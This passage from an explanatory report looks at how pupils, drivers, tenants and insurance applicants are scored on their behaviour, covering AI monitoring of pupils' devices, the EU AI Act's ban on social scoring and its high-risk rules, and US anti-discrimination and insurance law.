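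Attendance rose by 1.1 percentage points from 87%, and the share of pupils who met the requirement for moving up a grade rose by 4.7 points. A small average rise can have this effect if many pupils are just short of the requirement. Marks improved slightly in maths and in subjects that the texts did not cover, such as language, so parents don't seem to have pushed their children to neglect everything else. Recorded misbehaviour did not change on average, though it fell more among pupils at higher risk of failing.

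The effect on attendance was somewhat larger just after a text arrived and weakened over the following days. But the texts kept working throughout the school year, so parents did not learn to ignore them. The texts seem to have worked more by reminding parents repeatedly than by creating a new habit.

Parents probably responded because they learned something they didn't know and had some power to act on it. The Californian pupils learned nothing new from the awards, since they already knew they had been at school. The trials also differed in that the Philadelphia pupils missed far more school and so had more room to improve. But Rogers worked on both the awards and the letters, so the difference in results doesn't just reflect a research team favouring its own method.

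### Software that watches pupils' devices

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor pupils online for US schools. Twelve offered monitoring around the clock, ten used AI to flag pupils' activity, and only six mentioned staff who review the flags. Two offered to respond to crises themselves, which could include calling the police.

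O'Daffer and Bloss found little research on whether school monitoring software works. The evidence is mostly from surveys, which can't show whether pupils behave better or are safer, but do suggest that pupils say less. In CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022), about half of pupils said they were not comfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew the school was monitoring them. Among pupils with a learning difference or physical disability, more than six in ten said this. CDT (2024) found that discomfort with monitoring had grown, although fewer pupils and teachers reported that incidents had reached the police.

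The software could defeat its purpose if pupils who are thinking about self-harm stop searching for help on school laptops. The number of alerts would fall, but the pupils would be no safer. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

Schools also use the alerts for discipline more than for support. Among teachers whose schools had monitoring software, 78% said it had helped identify pupils for discipline, while 54% said it had put pupils in touch with a counsellor or similar help, according to Education Week (2022). CDT's *Hand in Hand* cites an Associated Press report from August 2025 on false alarms that led to pupils being called to the office and even arrested.

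In the 2022 survey, 55% of Hispanic pupils, 48% of Black pupils and 41% of white pupils said they or someone else at their school had got into trouble because of monitoring, according to K-12 Dive. Because the question covers the whole school, the gap may reflect Black and Hispanic pupils attending stricter schools rather than being treated differently from their classmates. LGBTQ+ pupils also reported more discipline than others, according to Education Week (2023). Unlike the Florida study of speeding tickets, which compared drivers who had done the same thing, none of these surveys compared pupils whose behaviour was the same.

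### How a child's score differs from a driver's

Drivers control their own speed, but a seven-year-old can't decide when the family leaves for school. That is one reason to send attendance figures to parents. Teenagers have more control, but no pupil can change the family income or school size that went into Wisconsin's score. An incentive aimed at pupils would therefore reward or punish some of them for what their parents or the state had done.

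Consent is also weaker than in insurers' own programmes, partly because even an informed parent's agreement is not the child's. In the survey that CSBA describes, 88% of teachers said their school monitored pupils' online activity, but only 45% of parents knew about it. CDT found in 2024 that most parents would opt their child out of several school uses of technology and algorithms if they could.

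Children also change quickly, so an old record is a poorer guide to them. Wisconsin's high schools mainly used scores from eighth grade to decide which new pupils needed attention. If a school uses the score to offer help, a mistake matters less as the school gets to know the pupil. A score that decided admission could keep a child out of a school for years because of how they behaved at 12, and the school that turned them away would never find out whether it had been wrong.

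Drivers can usually buy insurance without monitoring, but a family that objects to a public school's score may have to move house or pay for a private school. Device monitoring is easier to escape, but only for families with money. In a 2021 survey, 71% of teachers reported monitoring on school-issued devices and 16% on pupils' own, according to THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021). Pupils who have only the school's laptop can't keep a search private by using their own.

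## Where does the law separate risk scoring from social scoring?

The European Union bans scores that lead to people being treated worse in a setting unrelated to the data, or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. An insurer there may charge a speeding driver more for car insurance, but a landlord probably isn't allowed to reject that driver as a tenant because of the same score. The United States has no such general ban. Its laws mostly concern whether a score is accurate, whether it predicts risk and whether it harms a protected group.

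### The European ban, clause by clause

The ban on social scoring is in Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It has applied to companies and public bodies since February 2, 2025, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Evans and Nance's *Prohibited practices under the AI Act*. The most detailed official interpretation is the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban began. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding.

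A score is illegal only if it meets three conditions. The first is that someone sells or uses an AI system, which the Act defines as one that infers from its input how to produce predictions, decisions or other outputs. A points table that officials wrote by hand would not qualify. A standard insurance formula is a less clear case, because a computer estimates its weights from past claims but the method is decades old.

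Second, the system must evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time", based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. According to the guidelines, a single rating from one situation is normally not enough. Social behaviour is a very broad category that includes paying debts and obeying traffic rules. Personal characteristics can be known, inferred or predicted, so a system that guesses someone's reliability from other data is also covered.

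Third, the score must lead to detrimental or unfavourable treatment that is at least one of the following:

- in a social context unrelated to the one where the data originated
- unjustified, or disproportionate to the behaviour or its gravity

Treatment can be unfavourable without causing any particular harm. Rewarding some people can count, because it leaves others worse off by comparison. The score doesn't have to be the only reason for the decision, but it must play a sufficiently important part. It makes no difference whether the company that uses the score is the one that calculated it.

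A driving score built from six months of trips could easily meet the second condition, and a surcharge is unfavourable treatment. Whether it is legal therefore depends on context and proportion. The guidelines give examples on both sides:

| Field | Allowed | Banned |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Raising a car premium because telematics shows speeding or other unsafe driving, if the increase is proportionate | Refusing life insurance or raising its price because of unrelated spending data from a bank |
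| Credit | Scoring borrowers on income, expenses and other relevant finances | Deciding on a housing loan from unrelated personal characteristics |
| Public benefits | Checking for fraud with relevant, lawfully collected data | Checking for fraud with a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media |
| Everyday conduct | Faster refunds for shoppers who return few products | Withdrawing benefits from residents partly because of late library books |

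An organisation that uses a score must be able to show regulators that its data are relevant and that the resulting treatment is proportionate. Nobody has yet tested these boundaries in an enforcement case. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that no regulator had announced any action under the social scoring ban.

### High-risk scores and the new timetable

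The Act allows some scores but classes them as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, data quality checks and human oversight. The table follows the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

| Use | High-risk? | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Motor insurance | No | – |
| Life and health insurance | Yes | Assessing individuals' risk and setting their premiums |
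| Credit | Yes | Credit scores for loans and for essential services such as housing or electricity, but not fraud detection |
| Education | Yes | Admission, school assignment, final grades and the level a pupil can enter |
| Public benefits | Yes | Eligibility and priority, including for social housing |

An exercise score used to price life insurance would therefore be high-risk, while a driving score used to price car insurance would not. A tool like Allegheny County's, which ranks homeless people for housing, would probably be high-risk if a European authority used it. Wisconsin's dropout score is harder to classify, because the draft excludes software that tracks pupils' progress and gives teachers insights without deciding grades or places.

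Systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk category, unless they profile people, as behavioural scoring systems nearly always do.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems date from May 2026, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*). The guidelines will determine which life and health insurance pricing models the EU AI Act covers, according to *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, which Hadjistyllis (2026) wrote for the European actuaries' association.

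The high-risk duties for the uses in the table were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, postponed them:

- From December 2, 2027, they apply to the high-risk uses in the table.
- From August 2, 2028, they apply to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.
- By August 2, 2030, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if the systems were already in use.

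A private company's system already on the market before the relevant start date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A life insurer therefore has a reason to launch a new pricing model before December 2027. The ban on social scoring has no such exemption.

The same regulation makes it easier to test scores for discrimination. The amended Act lets organisations process sensitive data, such as customers' race, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and it extends this permission to systems that are not high-risk. A motor insurer could use such data to test a driving score, though the high-risk rules would not require this.

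### Three cases

**A driving score that sets a car premium** is the clearest case, because the Commission uses it as an example of legal scoring. The data come from driving and the price covers the risk of driving. But the example mentions only speeding and unsafe driving, and a score may also penalise night trips. A nurse who drives home carefully at 3 a.m. has a higher risk of crashing without having behaved badly. Charging her more is legal if "proportionate" means in proportion to expected claims, but the insurer has a weaker case if it means in proportion to misconduct. The first reading fits insurance better, since the guidelines justify the higher premium by the higher risk of an accident, but the Act refers to behaviour "or its gravity", which suggests the second.

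**Using the same score to choose tenants** is probably illegal, because driving and renting are different social contexts and rejection is clearly unfavourable. Even if a landlord could show that careful drivers pay their rent more reliably, that correlation would probably not be enough. The guidelines call for an "apparent connection" between the data and the purpose, and almost any two records of people's lives are slightly correlated. Refusing someone a home because they brake hard could also be disproportionate.

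If a court did accept the landlord's argument, the high-risk duties might not apply to the score either. The list of high-risk uses covers private renting mainly through credit scores, which measure whether people can and will pay. A driving score that a landlord used to predict noise or damage would not clearly be a credit score.

**A school place that depends on parents' conduct.** The closest example in the guidelines is an agency that scores families on information such as parents' mental health, unemployment and social behaviour, then takes children away even for minor matters such as traffic fines. Losing a school place is less serious, but a school that ranked children by their parents' fines or unpaid taxes would probably fall under both parts of the third condition, because the data would come from an unrelated context and the child would suffer for the parents' conduct. The ban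 covers treatment of "certain natural persons or groups of persons", so it can apply even when the person harmed is not the one whose conduct was scored.

Authorities may still consider a family's circumstances. The draft high-risk guidelines accept software that assigns school places by home address, siblings and parental status, but class it as high-risk. Giving priority to children whose parents volunteer at the school would be a harder case, because volunteering is connected with the school but is difficult for parents who work long hours.

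### Where lawyers disagree

Lawyers differ on how far the ban reaches into ordinary business. *EU AI Act unpacked 24*, by the law firm Freshfields, calls the Commission's interpretation "notably broad". Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, warns in *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) that recommending insurance premiums or assessing creditworthiness could be social scoring if the assessment uses unrelated personal characteristics. The Future of Privacy Forum, by contrast, says the ban has a high threshold and expects data protection law to deal with many of the practices that fall below it.

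Much depends on whether "unrelated" refers to where the data came from or to their relevance. Suppose a life insurer finds cigarette purchases in an applicant's bank records. Smoking is relevant to life expectancy, and the insurer could legally ask about it on a form, but the applicant did not produce the bank records by applying for insurance. The relevance of the data would favour the insurer, but their source would count against it. The Commission's guidelines use both tests. Their life insurance example doesn't settle the question, because it assumes that the spending data are unrelated.

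Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, distinguishes credit scoring, which analyses financial flows, from social scoring, which often combines data from several contexts that have no obvious bearing on the decision. But Górski also notes that researchers have tested credit scores that use people's social networks, which would make the distinction less clear. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive addresses this by requiring lenders to use relevant financial information and prohibiting them from getting it from social networks.

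How much an organisation has to explain is also disputed. In a case involving Dun & Bradstreet, the EU's highest court held that people have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. Górski argues that a list of weights does not satisfy the right to an explanation in credit law, and that a lender should also have to give a legal justification for its decision. By the same standard, an insurer would have to tell a driver not only that night trips made up 20% of the score, but also why it is entitled to charge for them.

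### The American approach

US law regulates scoring industry by industry. States regulate insurance prices, and their laws generally prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A telematics surcharge usually meets this standard if the insurer can show that the surcharge matches expected claims. Some states also ban particular factors. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't allow credit scores in car insurance pricing, and California still excludes telematics after AB 311 failed.

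The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that assemble information about people and sell it for decisions on credit, insurance, jobs or housing. It limits who can buy a report and for what purpose, gives people a right to dispute mistakes, and requires a notice when a report leads to a refusal or a higher price. It does not generally require each fact in a report to come from a context related to the decision. A landlord permitted to buy a tenant screening report could therefore get one that includes a driving score, as long as the seller followed the rules on accuracy and disputes.

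A rejected tenant could also invoke the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act covers disparate impact, so a tenant could challenge a score that disproportionately excluded Black applicants, for example because it penalised night shifts. The landlord would then have to show a legitimate need for the score. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but private plaintiffs can still sue, as they did in *Louis v. SafeRent*. An irrelevant score that affected every protected group equally would be much harder to challenge.

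The nearest authority for the school case is constitutional. In *Plyler v. Doe* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that denied free schooling to children who were in the country illegally, partly because it punished them for their parents' conduct. The ruling concerned exclusion from public schooling altogether, so it does not clearly protect a child who loses a place at a preferred school.

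Colorado has gone further than most states. A 2021 law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms based on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or other protected traits. A practice counts as unfair discrimination only if it has a disproportionately negative effect on a group and that effect exceeds what the underlying risk reasonably explains. In the earlier night-driving example, the law would probably allow the 36% higher price for group B but not a 60% higher price. The state first required life insurers to set up controls on these algorithms, then extended the rule to car and health insurers in October 2025.

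Colorado's broader AI law, passed in 2024, covers high-risk systems that help decide access to housing, education, credit, insurance and other important services. The original text requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess their systems' effects, give reasons for unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal. It targets discrimination and has no rule against using data from an unrelated context. Insurers that follow the 2021 law count as complying. In August 2025 the legislature moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, which gave it another session to revise the law, so what companies have to do in late 2026 may differ from the 2024 text.

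### Should data stay in its original context?

Such a rule reflects what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, the principle that information should move only in ways that fit the setting where people shared it. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to an employer. EU data protection law has a related principle, purpose limitation, which restricts the reuse of personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one.

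One argument for the principle is that people can't respond sensibly to a score if they don't know where it will be used. A driver who brakes late can learn to leave more space, but can't guess that a landlord will consider their braking three years later. Using a score more widely can also make it less useful for its original purpose, because people have more reason to game it.

The principle is becoming harder to apply as people use software in more parts of their lives. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act does not adequately protect contextual integrity when AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, handle both personal and professional information.

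The main reply is that data from other contexts can help people with little or no credit history. A young renter or recent immigrant may have paid every bill on time without creating a record that lenders can see. Rent reporting can give such people a credit score, as it did in the Urban Institute's trial. A strict rule against moving data between contexts could prevent this and leave lenders with cruder proxies.

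Whether extra data help depends on what the decision-maker would do without them. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants with no credit history would pay their rent reliably (invented numbers). Data from another context split the 100 into two groups of 50, with 45 reliable payers in one and 35 in the other.

| Landlord's minimum chance of payment | Accepted without the data | Accepted with the data |
|---|---|---|
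| 85% | 0 | 50 |
| 75% | 100 | 50 |

The data help 50 people get a home from the stricter landlord. But the more lenient landlord now rejects 50 people it would have accepted, 35 of whom would have paid.

Rent history is much easier to justify using than driving or social media data, because paying rent, like repaying a loan, is a regular financial obligation. A relevance test could allow it while excluding a driving score. The case for using less closely related data is weaker, partly because they may predict little, as phone use did in the Kenyan experiment. Górski also warns that seemingly neutral data can act as proxies for race or sex.

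Letting applicants choose whether to share such data would protect their privacy better than collecting it secretly. But as can happen in car insurance, those with good records could share them until not sharing is taken as a sign of a bad one. Applicants who have no record, or want to keep theirs private, could then be worse off than if nobody were allowed to share.
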